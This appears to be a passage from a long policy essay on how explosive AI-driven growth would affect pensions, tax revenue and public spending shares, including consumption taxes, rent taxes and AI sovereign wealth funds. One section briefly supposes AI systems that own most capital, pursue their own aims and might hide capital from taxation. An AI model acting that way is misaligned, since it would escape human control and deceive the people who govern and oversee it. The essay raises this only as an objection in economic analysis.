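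Official poverty measures already reflect this disagreement. The US poverty line rises only with prices, while the EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median. If every income rose tenfold, poverty would almost vanish by the American measure and stay the same by the European one.

Past behaviour gives each side some support. Dynan and colleagues note that real median personal income in the United States has risen by more than 50% in half a century, yet few people support cutting benefits or raising taxes. If people thought of need as fixed, they should have become more willing, as they got richer, to let benefits fall relative to incomes. But pensions in Germany and Sweden have fallen relative to average incomes for decades while keeping their real value.

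Britain linked its basic state pension to prices from 1980, and over the next three decades the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Parliament then restored the link to earnings, with effect from 2011. So voters tolerated the relative decline for a long time, but not indefinitely. If wages grew by 30% a year, a price-linked pension would fall as far relative to earnings in about 18 months, and pensioners would surely notice sooner.

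Even someone who thinks benefits should be set by absolute need might reject linking them only to a general price index in the tenfold economy. Suppose a frail pensioner needs ten hours of help a week at $30 an hour, or $15,600 a year. If carers' pay rose tenfold along with other wages, the same help would cost $156,000, and a pension of $24,000 would no longer cover it. The index used for Social Security would reflect only part of this increase, because it tracks the spending of urban wage earners and clerical workers, who buy little of this care. If machines could provide the help cheaply, the old pension might be more than enough.

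The existing rule would still matter if legislators could not agree on changing it. When pensions follow prices, people who want them to keep up with incomes need a majority to change the law, and their opponents only have to block it. When pensions follow GDP, the people who want them to grow more slowly need the majority. Two countries with the same voters and the same AI boom could therefore have very different spending shares for years because one had linked its pensions to prices and the other to GDP.

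## What the state can collect when income moves from labour to capital

A government can borrow for some years, but in the long run it can't spend much more than it collects, so pensions and public services can keep up with GDP only if tax revenue does too. Revenue as a share of GDP depends on tax rates and the tax base, which is the income or spending the government taxes. If wages are half of GDP, a 40% tax on wages raises 20% of GDP. Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, and an AI boom would probably move income from wages to profits. Revenue could then shrink as a share of GDP even while growing quickly in real terms.

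### What governments tax now

Workers in the EU received 51.9% of value added in 2023, according to the national accounts data that Bastani and colleagues use. EU GDP, which also includes taxes on products, is about 11% larger than value added. The 51.9% figure counts everything that self-employed people earn as capital income, so it understates labour's share. In the United States, the labour share was 57% in 2023, according to *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), an article from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington.

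EU governments take 37.0% of labour income in taxes and social contributions, but only 19.6% of capital income. The United States has a similar gap. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the top federal rate is 37% on wages, 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Americans also hold much of their capital in tax-protected retirement accounts and endowments.

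Taxes on labour bring in two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026). Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* puts the figure at around 84%, but it counts all income tax as a tax on workers, including what people pay on dividends and business profits. The British figure is 42%, so Britain would lose a smaller share of its revenue if wages shrank.

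### A European budget in one equation

Bastani and colleagues ask whether AI would widen or narrow European deficits if tax rates stayed as they are. They write the deficit before interest, as a share of value added, as

$$b=x-t_L\lambda-t_K(1-\lambda)-t_C(1-x)-r.$$

Here $x$ is spending on public services, $\lambda$ is the labour share, and $t_L$, $t_K$ and $t_C$ are the tax rates on labour, capital and consumption. The consumption tax applies only to private consumption, because public services are not sold to consumers. The last term, $r$, is all other taxes minus transfers and other spending, and Bastani and colleagues hold it constant as a share of value added.

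The two middle terms account for most of their result. When one percent of national income moves from workers to owners of capital, the government loses 37.0% of that amount in revenue from labour and gains 19.6% in revenue from capital. The deficit widens by 0.174 points of value added for every point the labour share falls.

To work out how far it falls, they divide the economy into public services and a private sector that makes everything else. Production in each consists of many tasks, some of which machines can do. Judging by capital's share of income, machines now do 54% of the tasks in the private sector and 22% in public services. In the benchmark scenario, they assume for illustration that AI raises the private-sector share by 5 percentage points and the public-services share by 2.5, and that each newly automated task costs 20% less at first.

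The government then follows one of two rules. It can hold public services fixed, with the same number of school places and operations as before, or let them follow demand, providing what households would choose if they had to pay the full cost.

| Change in points of value added | Services follow demand | Services held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| From spending on public services | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| From the tax base | +0.79 | +0.91 |
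| Deficit before interest | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| *Growth of real output* | *12.3%* | *14.0%* |

(The first row includes a small change in consumption tax, and the figures are rounded.)

If services follow demand, the deficit widens almost entirely because the tax base shifts from labour to capital, which makes tax receipts rise more slowly than the economy grows. The private sector accounts for 81.7% of value added, so the labour share falls by about $0.817\times5+0.183\times2.5\approx4.5$ points, and multiplying that by 0.174 gives 0.79 points. Spending adds little to the deficit because public services grow by 11%, nearly as fast as the economy, and their relative cost rises by only 1.5%.

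If the government holds services fixed, it loses slightly more from the tax base, but the same services now take about 16% of value added instead of 18%, which more than offsets the loss. Services could grow by up to 7.3% without widening the deficit, compared with the 11.3% that households would want. Whether AI improves the budget therefore depends mainly on a political choice about how much to expand services, which the model does not determine.

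Automating public services faster helps the budget only if the government holds services fixed. When services follow demand and the private sector automates by 5 points, the deficit widens by 0.83 points if public services don't automate and by 0.92 points if they automate equally fast. The extra automation raises output without raising wages, so all of the extra income goes to owners of capital, whom governments tax lightly. Meanwhile, households demand more services because the economy is larger.

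The effect is larger where the gap between taxes on labour and capital is wider. Slovakia taxes labour 29 points more heavily than capital, and its deficit widens by 1.43 points. In Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points, the deficit widens by 0.41 points.

Some of the model's assumptions may make these results too pessimistic, and others too optimistic. The model assumes transfers keep pace with GDP, but if they rose only with prices, they would fall by about 2.0 points of value added, which would more than cancel the 0.87. On the other hand, everyone keeps a job and wages rise by 2.8%, because companies can rent as many machines as they like at a constant price. With a fixed stock of machines, wages fall by 9% or 10%, and the effects on the deficit shrink to +0.47 and −0.34. A worldwide AI boom would probably fall between these cases, since every country would be bidding for the same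 chips.

### Machines that belong to foreigners

Europeans may not own the AI systems that take over their work. If residents keep the capital they have and foreign investors finance all the capital that AI adds, residents own about 80% of the capital in the country. If the government then taxes only residents' capital income, its deficit widens by 2.9 percentage points of value added under either rule for public services.

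The rules give the same result because residents' income grows only through wages, so residents ask for hardly any more public services than before. Neither the consumption tax nor the tax on capital applies to income that goes abroad. A European government could therefore lose far more revenue from foreign ownership of the new machines than from the fall in the labour share.

Taxing capital in the country where companies use it prevents most of this loss. The deficit then widens by 0.8 points if services follow demand and by 0.2 if the government holds them fixed. However, Bastani and colleagues assume that foreign investors keep supplying machines on the same terms after paying the tax, which is doubtful if another country taxes them less.

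### If the labour share fell to zero

In the largest scenario that Bastani and colleagues consider, the labour share falls by about ten points. Explosive growth could lower it much further, as in Restrepo's model, where it approaches zero. The budget equation from Bastani and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the revenue that would be lost, though this extrapolates far beyond anything they modelled. At unchanged tax rates, a fall in the labour share from 51.9% to zero would reduce revenue by $51.9\times0.174\approx9$ points of value added.

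| Labour share | Taxes on labour, % of value added | Taxes on capital | Total | Real revenue in the tenfold economy, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.9% (today) | 19.2 | 9.4 | 28.6 | 10 times |
| 30% | 11.1 | 13.7 | 24.8 | 8.7 times |
| 6% | 2.2 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 7.2 times |
| 0% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 6.8 times |

Nine points of value added is about 8% of GDP. If borrowing and all other revenue stayed the same relative to GDP, the EU's spending share could be at most about 42%, down from 49.8%. That would be a large cut by the standards of ordinary politics, but the state would be much richer than it is now. These two taxes alone would raise almost twice today's total value added. The state could replace everything workers now earn, and the remaining revenue would still be five times what the two taxes bring in today.

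This makes it hard to argue that automation would bankrupt the state if the economy had grown tenfold. The danger is greater if AI replaces workers without raising output much. If output grew by only 20% and the labour share fell to zero, revenue from the two taxes would fall by 18% in real terms, just as most of the population lost its income.

The calculation also depends on taxing the new capital income at today's average rate. That average includes property taxes and taxes on self-employed people, which AI companies would hardly pay. If the new owners halved their rate to 9.8%, revenue in the tenfold economy would be about 3.4 times today's, and these taxes would bring in less than 10% of value added.

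### How much of an American boom reaches the Treasury

American estimates of the same problem assume much smaller booms. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn, economists at the Yale Budget Lab, calculated in July 2026 that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, above the official projection. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*.

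The shift towards capital costs the government about half of the extra revenue it might have collected. If revenue would otherwise have kept pace with GDP, it would slip from 17% of GDP to about 16.5%. The economy grows by 3.3% a year in this scenario. Axios points out that the projected deficit for 2030 is about ten times the revenue gain. Iselin and Nunn add that revenue also depends on pay differences among workers. Higher earners pay higher tax rates, so revenue would rise if AI mostly helped people who are already well paid.

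Dynan and colleagues estimate that owners of capital would pay 15% of their gains from AI in federal tax. Federal taxes take about 10% of the return on a new investment that only just covers its funding cost, and about 28% of larger profits and of gains on existing assets. The 28% rate combines the 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% tax on capital gains, which is low because owners can put off selling and their heirs escape tax on gains made before they inherit. They assume an equal mix of the two kinds of income, which gives a rate of 19%, and lower it to 15% to allow for evasion.

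The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% in tax on all their income. If the gains that go to capital in the most extreme scenario reached these households as a mix of pay and profits instead, federal debt would fall by 94% of GDP over 30 years rather than 49%.

The 15% figure is rough, since several of its inputs are assumptions. Applied to the economy ten times today's size, it gives a result close to the European one. If the government took 15% of all the additional income, instead of the 21% it takes from households on average, federal revenue would fall from 17% of GDP to about 13%, but in real terms it would be more than seven times today's.

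### Whether the labour share will fall that far

ITIF thinks these worries are overblown. Its calculation starts with a labour share of 57% and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion. With ordinary growth, revenue reaches about $4.9 trillion a year later. The labour share would have to drop to about 52% in that year to bring revenue below $4.7 trillion. To keep revenue below that level for a decade, the share would have to keep falling, to about 21% by year ten. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year.

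ITIF's arithmetic is correct, but it measures revenue in dollars, not as a share of GDP. GDP in its example grows by roughly half over ten years, partly through inflation. If the government still collected $4.7 trillion, its revenue would fall from about 17% of GDP to 11%, and it would have to pay its staff and suppliers at the higher prices. A fall in the labour share much smaller than 36 points would therefore be a serious problem for anyone who wants the state's share to stay the same.

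ITIF's method also overstates the loss, because it subtracts the tax that workers no longer pay but doesn't add the tax that owners of capital would pay on the same income. Even so, applying the method to the tenfold economy with a labour share of zero leaves revenue at about 7% of GDP, which is roughly four times today's revenue in real terms. ITIF's claim about dollar revenue would therefore hold even if its claim about jobs were completely wrong.

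The forecast is based on history. Workers who lost jobs to earlier machines mostly found others, and the American labour share stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. But the 2023 figure is at the bottom of that range. The economist Paul Krugman argues that the share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom and will now fall faster, because data centres use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. American companies' pre-tax earnings rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026), although one year doesn't establish a trend.

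ITIF's reassuring forecast could easily be right for the next ten years. In the studies that Bastani and colleagues cite, the labour share fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, and even at the faster pace the EU's labour share would take about 260 years to reach zero. A stable labour share is much harder to combine with explosive growth, because in Trammell and Korinek's account full automation causes both the growth and the fall in the labour share. The forecast therefore applies mostly to futures in which the economy is still a long way from growing tenfold.

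The Tax Foundation, another Washington think tank, warns against designing taxes for extreme AI scenarios and recommends reforms that would make sense in any of them. That seems sensible for the next budget, but it leaves open which taxes could finance a state if labour income dwindled.

### Taxing what people consume

Raising the tax on wages would not work for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can collect from labour, as a share of GDP, is

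$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\eta\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the labour share and $\eta$ is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1%. With $\eta=0.5$, the ceiling is 41% of GDP at the EU's present labour share. It drops to 18% if the labour share is 20%, and to less than 6% if it is 6%.

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxation to change in two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so the government should mainly tax consumption. Under a 25% consumption tax, $125 buys $100 worth of goods, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. A steady consumption tax therefore works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on the wealth people already have.

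A consumption tax also penalises saving less than a tax on investment returns does. Suppose someone saves $100 at 5% interest for 30 years. Without tax, she ends up with $432. If the government takes 30% of the interest each year, she ends up with $281, or 35% less, while someone who spends the $100 immediately pays nothing. A consumption tax reduces what both of them can buy by the same proportion. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing a tax on ordinary investment returns with a higher consumption tax can make everyone better off. The proof assumes that nobody faces limits on borrowing and that differences in people's earning power stay constant over time, which are strong assumptions for an economy in upheaval.

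They estimate that the United States could replace all its taxes, federal, state and local, with a consumption tax of about 37.5%. Total revenue is about 25% of GDP and consumption about two-thirds of income. The rate would have to be higher if the owners of AI reinvested most of their income. Extending the calculation gives:

| Consumption as a share of output | Tax rate needed to raise 25% of GDP | Rate needed in the tenfold economy to raise only today's real revenue |
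|---|---|---|
| 67% (today) | 37.5% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 42% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 83% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 250% | 25% |

Explosive growth need not make a consumption tax unworkable. In the simplest model of 30% growth, people reinvest 40% of output and consume 60%, so the tax rate would have to be 42%. A tax rate of 250%, by contrast, would raise the price of a $100 purchase to $350, and people would go to great lengths to avoid paying.

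In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl finds the first stage less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and many Americans pay no tax on what they save for retirement, which makes their income tax work much like a consumption tax. Weinzierl also expects that in a time of abundance, relatively low tax rates would pay for the state's activities, including redistribution.

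Weinzierl is right that the tools exist, at least outside the United States, which has no federal value-added tax. But low rates would be enough only if the state let its share of GDP fall. If relative prices don't change, a rate of 3.8% would pay for today's American government in an economy ten times as large. Keeping the government at its present share of GDP would take 37.5%, however large the economy became. Weinzierl thinks it will be harder to support displaced workers and ensure that they still see the political system as legitimate. He doubts that a universal basic income would be enough and suggests large subsidies for work, which would need a lot of revenue.

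High consumption taxes have practical limits too. They give people a reason to hide sales from the tax authority and to do more for themselves at home. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, a dishwasher becomes more expensive relative to washing up by hand. As with other taxes, the waste this causes grows faster than the rate, so it might be tolerable at 40% and severe at 80%. Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on ordinary investment returns as a second-best way to redistribute when a government can't raise the consumption tax further.

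### Profits above what investors need

Taxing unusually large profits would do less harm. Economists use "rent" for any return beyond what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile. If a company would build a data centre for a 10% return and earns 40%, the government could in principle take most of the extra 30 points and the company would still build it. Rents might come from land, radio spectrum, a dataset that nobody else can copy, or a lack of competitors. Separating rents from ordinary returns raises little money in the 2020s, when capital receives only about a third of American income, but it would raise far more if capital received nearly all of it.

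A cash-flow tax lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once. At a rate of 30%, the deduction on a $100 million project saves the company $30 million in tax. The government has in effect paid for 30% of the project, and it later takes 30% of the proceeds. It gains nothing overall if the proceeds have a present value of $100 million, and $15 million if they have a present value of $150 million.

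The design largely answers ITIF's objection that taxing capital more would discourage investment and research and weaken American companies against Chinese ones. That objection applies to taxes on ordinary returns. But a true cash-flow tax has to pay companies when they make losses, which few treasuries would want to do. It's also hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky bet. A company that earns 40% on its AI investments may have taken the same risk as several rivals that lost everything.

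Price and Suresh (2026) suggest in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* that policymakers could consider special taxes, regulation or even nationalisation if a few companies make windfall profits. Special taxes might raise the state's share of spending a lot by paying for transfers. Regulation that forced AI companies to lower their prices could help the people who would receive those transfers, while leaving the spending share almost unchanged.

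Other proposals would tax what AI uses or produces. Korinek and Lockwood judge these taxes by whether they fall on consumers or producers. A tax on the AI services that households buy works as a consumption tax, and governments could collect it through existing sales taxes. A tax on computing hardware or factory robots makes investment more expensive, so Korinek and Lockwood would use it in the first stage only if consumption taxes had reached their limit.

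### AI systems that keep what they earn

In the second stage of Korinek and Lockwood's account, AI systems own or control most capital and use what they produce to build more of it. This could happen if a few people owned the AI industry and already consumed as much as they wanted, or if the systems pursued aims of their own. Consumption taxes and current taxes on company profits would then miss most of the economy. Brookings' *Future tax policy* notes that AI companies would show little taxable profit if they reinvested most of their surplus.

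Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. If people take too much now, there will be less to take later. Let $K$ be the AI system's capital and $R$ what each unit has become after a year, including the original unit and leaving out what the system uses for its own purposes. With a tax rate $\tau$,

$$\text{human consumption}=\tau RK,\qquad K_{\text{next year}}=(1-\tau)RK.$$

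In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4% a year. This tax rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or on its goals.

A 4% tax can take a large share of income because it applies to the whole stock of capital every year. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, so that $R=1.2$, and the AI system uses nothing for itself. The tax then takes 4.8% of the year's starting capital, which is 24% of the year's income. All human consumption in the model comes from this tax, so the state would pay out 24% of output and people would have no other income. The economy would still grow by about 15% a year.

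That answer is sensitive to modest changes in assumptions about people's patience and preferences. If people care more about evening out consumption between the present and a much richer future, the best rate in Korinek and Lockwood's example rises to about 11%. By the same arithmetic, the state would then take 63% of output and growth would fall to about 7%. With no change in technology, the state's share moves from well below today's European level to well above it.

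Weinzierl sees little difficulty at this stage if people still control AI. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and with such abundance it would hardly matter if the tax discouraged some investment. Taxing the owners might also persuade everyone else that the system deserves their support. If people do not control AI, he asks why it would let them tax it at all. This is a serious objection to the second stage as Korinek and Lockwood present it, because their AI system owns everything and decides how to use it, yet pays its tax in full and never tries to hide its capital. The harvesting formula is useful only if people keep control of the law and can enforce it.

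### Capital that can move

Long before anything like that, governments would have to tax owners who can take their capital elsewhere. Dynan and colleagues warn that without international coordination, a higher tax on capital would raise less revenue and do more damage to growth than it would in a closed economy. Owners can't move a finished data centre, but they can build the next one abroad. They can also shift profits on paper, as multinationals have done by booking theirs in Ireland.

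When capital can leave the country, a tax rise can increase the state's spending share while leaving the state with less money and its citizens poorer. Suppose capital earns all the income in a country with a GDP of 100 and a tax rate of 20%. The government doubles the rate to 40%, and 60% of the capital leaves. GDP falls to 40 and revenue falls from 20 to 16, but revenue as a share of GDP doubles.

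Competition for data centres, by contrast, would push tax revenue down relative to GDP. If each government cut its tax rate to attract them, revenue would fall everywhere, even though voters in every country might have preferred the old rates. Governments with something AI companies can't do without, such as cheap power or a large market, could keep their rates higher for longer.

Some taxes are harder to escape than others. A value-added tax depends on where the customer lives, so a company can't avoid it by moving its servers. A land tax is also hard to avoid because land can't be moved. A wealth tax is easier to escape because people can move. Even so, research cited by Dynan and colleagues on a proposed billionaire tax in California finds that a permanent wealth tax could raise substantial revenue, even after allowing for those who left. It estimates that those billionaires pay income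 tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth a year.

The United States could also collect more from capital without a new tax. Dynan and colleagues report a proposal by Zachary Liscow, a legal scholar, to restore earlier, higher rates on top incomes and company profits and to end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. Liscow estimates that existing taxes already apply to about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1%, counting gains on assets they haven't sold as income.

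Whichever of these taxes a government chose, it would get less help from employers, who now report what they pay their staff. It would need to know who owned the machines, what they were worth and where the income went. Building the capacity to collect this information takes years, and an economy growing at 30% a year would double in less than three years.

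## Ways to share an AI windfall and their effect on the spending share

AI might bring a windfall of very large income to the owners of AI companies, computing capacity and other capital. A government that manages to tax these owners could send everyone cash or provide more free services. It could also arrange for people to own some of the capital themselves, so that the income reaches them without a tax. A family might be equally well off in each case, but the method would largely determine how big the state looked, because the spending share counts money that goes through a government budget and leaves out what companies pay their shareholders.

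### What $12,000 a person would cost

Suppose the United States paid every resident, child or adult, $12,000 a year. American GDP per person was about $86,000 in 2024, so the payment would cost 14% of GDP. If it replaced no other programme, government spending would rise from 35% of GDP to 49%, close to the European level.

If GDP per person grew tenfold to $860,000, paying everyone enough to buy what $12,000 buys today would cost 1.4% of GDP. If the payment rose in line with GDP per person, everyone would get $120,000 and the cost would stay at 14% of GDP.

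| | Today | Tenfold economy, payment fixed in real terms | Tenfold economy, payment tied to GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income per person from the scheme | $12,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Total, % of GDP | 14 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Spending share if the government pays it | 49% | 36% | 49% |
| Spending share if people receive it as dividends on their own shares | 35% | 35% | 35% |

In the last row, each American owns shares that pay her the same amount. The company pays her directly, so the money never enters a government budget. The state's share of spending might fall below 35%, because people with $12,000 in dividends would qualify for less income support.

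The difficulty is acquiring the shares, because somebody already owns them. At a yield of 5%, an annual dividend of $12,000 requires $240,000 of shares per person, or about $82 trillion for the whole country, nearly three times American GDP.

The 14% also overstates how much a cash payment would redistribute. If a flat 14% tax on all income funded the payment, someone who earns $86,000 would pay about $12,000 in tax and get $12,000 back. Her income would stay about the same, but the accounts would record $12,000 of government spending. Someone on $40,000 would gain $6,400, and someone on $200,000 would lose $16,000. A tax credit could produce the same final incomes with a much lower spending share.

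Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe an extreme case in which machines can do all essential work and capital receives nearly all income. If everyone owned an equal part of the capital, everyone would have the same income. A tax of almost 100% on capital income, paid out equally, would give the same result even if a few people kept legal title to the machines. The paper doesn't discuss the spending share, but it follows from the example that the state would need no budget for redistribution under equal ownership, while nearly all national income would pass through the budget under the tax.

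### Who owns the capital and who carries the risk

The methods also differ in what happens if the AI boom turns out smaller than people hoped:

| Method | Who owns the capital | What counts as government spending | If growth disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal cash payment | Private owners, whom the state taxes | The whole payment | The government has to cut the payment, raise taxes or borrow |
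| Free public services | Private owners, whom the state taxes | The full cost of the services | The government still has to pay the staff |
| Public wealth fund | The state | Dividends to citizens and any services the fund pays for, but not the purchase of shares | Payments fall, unless the government tops them up |
| Shares for each citizen | Citizens | Nothing, once citizens own the shares | Citizens' dividends fall |
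| Windfall clause | The companies' shareholders | Only what passes through a government budget | Companies owe little or nothing |

A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, is the simplest of these to run. No country has adopted one permanently, according to Growiec and colleagues, although trials have generally found that people work only slightly less. They expect owners of capital to lobby against linking the payment to growth, and they call it neutral for inequality unless the tax behind it redistributes. Whether it is neutral depends on the measure. If one person has $20,000 and another $200,000, giving each an extra $12,000 leaves the gap between them at $180,000 but cuts the ratio from 10 to 6.6.

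If a government promised the payment in expectation of a boom that didn't come, it would be in serious trouble, because the payment would cost 14% of GDP, more than twice the present federal deficit.

Free services would count as government spending just as cash does, but they would commit the state to providing a quantity of care or teaching, whatever its price. If the Baumol effect made care and teaching ten times as expensive, services that cost 14% of GDP today would still cost 14% in an economy ten times as large, while a payment fixed at $12,000 would cost 1.4% and buy only a tenth as much care or teaching as it does today. Giving cash instead of services therefore shifts the risk that nurses and teachers become expensive from the state to the people who need them.

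### Alaska's dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund is the best-known fund that pays ordinary people. Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the fund, which invests the money. Residents have received a dividend every year since 1982. In 2025 roughly 600,000 people got $1,000 each, which in total was a little under 1% of Alaska's GDP. American national accounts treat the dividend as a government transfer, so it raises the spending share even though Alaskans think of it as their part of the oil.

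The accounts' treatment is reasonable, because the state owns the fund and politicians decide what residents get. In 2016, after a collapse in oil prices caused a budget shortfall, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget, like any other spending. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's value each year, and most of that money now pays for ordinary government. The fund is worth more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident, so the 2025 dividend came to less than 1% of the fund's value per resident.

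Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980. When oil revenue fell, the state could have brought the tax back to protect the dividend, but its politicians chose to cut the dividend instead. A country that paid an AI dividend and stopped taxing wages might face the same choice in a downturn.

Two other states, Texas and New Mexico, have spent their funds mainly on education, according to Fortune (2026). A fund can therefore raise the spending share by paying for schools as well as by sending cheques. The share would stay the same if the fund reinvested all its income, or if the government used the income to replace a tax and kept spending unchanged.

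### Proposals for an American AI fund

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest American AI companies. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. Fortune reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

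Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. That is 1.2% of GDP, so the spending share would rise by 1.2 percentage points. The state's acquisition of half an industry would be a much larger event, but it would barely affect the spending share because holding shares is not spending. Accountants would probably record the levy as revenue in the year it happened.

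If the fund grew in line with GDP, the dividend in the tenfold economy would be about $10,300 a person and still cost 1.2% of GDP. Paying everyone $120,000 from half the stock would require the companies to pay out 28% of GDP to their shareholders, which is conceivable only if AI companies come to earn a very large part of national income. The senator's office expects the fund to eventually pay for health care, education and housing for all, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) also describes money for housing and other public needs. Public services on that scale would raise the spending share far more than the first cheques.

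A 5% payout is more than most large technology companies now give their shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends. The fund would have to sell some of its shares or press companies to pay out more. If it sold a twentieth of its holding each year, a 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years, though the stake could still grow in value if share prices rose by more than 5% a year.

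Sanders's office also says that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses rather than the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a 60% fall in their price would cut the yearly payment from about $1,030 to about $410. People who had come to rely on the money would press Congress to make up the difference from taxes, and the risk would then fall on the budget.

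In April, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it describes as "intentionally early and exploratory" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The document proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would cover every citizen, including people with no money in financial markets (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). In July, the company was reportedly discussing giving the federal government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026).

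*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) values OpenAI at $850 billion, which would make that 5% stake worth $42.5 billion, or $125 per American. A 5% return would pay each American about $6 a year. The stake would set a useful precedent, but it would not noticeably raise anyone's income unless OpenAI became many times more valuable or other companies provided similar stakes.

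Giving the public shares in AI companies has support in both parties. President Trump has said he wants to make Americans partners in the AI revolution, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, though Stan notes that no legal mechanism exists for giving the public shares in AI companies. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock. But Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about the 50% plan.

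### Insurance against not knowing

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments set up public funds, citizen shareholding and windfall clauses before AI has displaced much labour. Their main argument is that nobody knows how far AI will go. If it stalls, a stake pays little, but wages and the revenue from taxing them hold up. If AI transforms the economy, wage tax revenue shrinks and the stake pays a great deal, so the income arrives when the government needs it most.

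By a rough calculation, federal revenue could fall from 17% of GDP to about 13% in the tenfold economy at today's tax rates on capital. A public stake of half the AI companies' stock would fill that gap if the companies paid out 8% of GDP to all their shareholders. Current proposals are for much smaller stakes, and to pay out that much, AI companies would have to take in a far larger share of national income than they do now.

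Korinek and Lockwood prefer a fund to a tax on investment returns because a fund need not discourage investment. If the government buys shares with tax revenue, a company that builds a new data centre still earns the full return for its shareholders, including the government. Seizing shares, by contrast, works like a tax on existing capital. In their model, such a tax does no harm if it is unexpected and never repeated, but they regard it as impractical because investors have no reason to believe that a government will impose it only once. They don't discuss Sanders's bill, but their objection applies to it. If Congress took half of OpenAI, other founders might well build their companies abroad or keep their American sales under $200 million.

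Buying shares is also risky, because their price already reflects hopes of a boom. A government that bought at the peak would lose taxpayers' money if AI then stalled. Shares bought as insurance may instead end up protecting the companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that relied on AI dividends would hesitate to do anything that lowered the share price.

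It also matters which companies the fund owns. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to earn a large share of income at first and almost none later, because software can be copied onto any machine while chips and robots stay scarce. If they are right, a fund that held shares only in AI model developers would lose most of its income as the owners of data centres and robot factories grew rich. A fund that held shares in every large company would be safer.

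### Shares in people's own hands

A government could give the shares to citizens instead of keeping them, which economists call universal basic capital. In one version, which Growiec and colleagues attribute to Garman (2025), large firms would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, and the fund would issue equal "supershares" to everyone.

The payments would not need to be indexed, since dividends rise with the profits of the companies that pay them. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their holdings or accumulate other people's, or the shares would soon end up with the rich. In 1992, for example, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs for very little to buyers who became extremely wealthy.

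That condition makes it harder to tell a citizen's property from a government benefit. Payments from a share that nobody can sell, in a government-run fund, look a lot like Alaska's dividend, and statisticians might well count them as government spending. If independent managers ran the fund and citizens had enforceable rights to its income, the same payments would more likely count as private dividends. In the example of $120,000 a person, the fund's legal form could change measured government spending by 14 percentage points of GDP, even though everyone would receive the same amount. In either case, the original handover might count as a tax and a transfer, since the law would have compelled it, but only in the year it happened.

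Who owns the shares matters when a later government runs short of money. Alaska's legislature can cut the dividend in an ordinary budget, but taking shares that belong to citizens would mean expropriating every voter in the country, and courts would be more likely to stop it.

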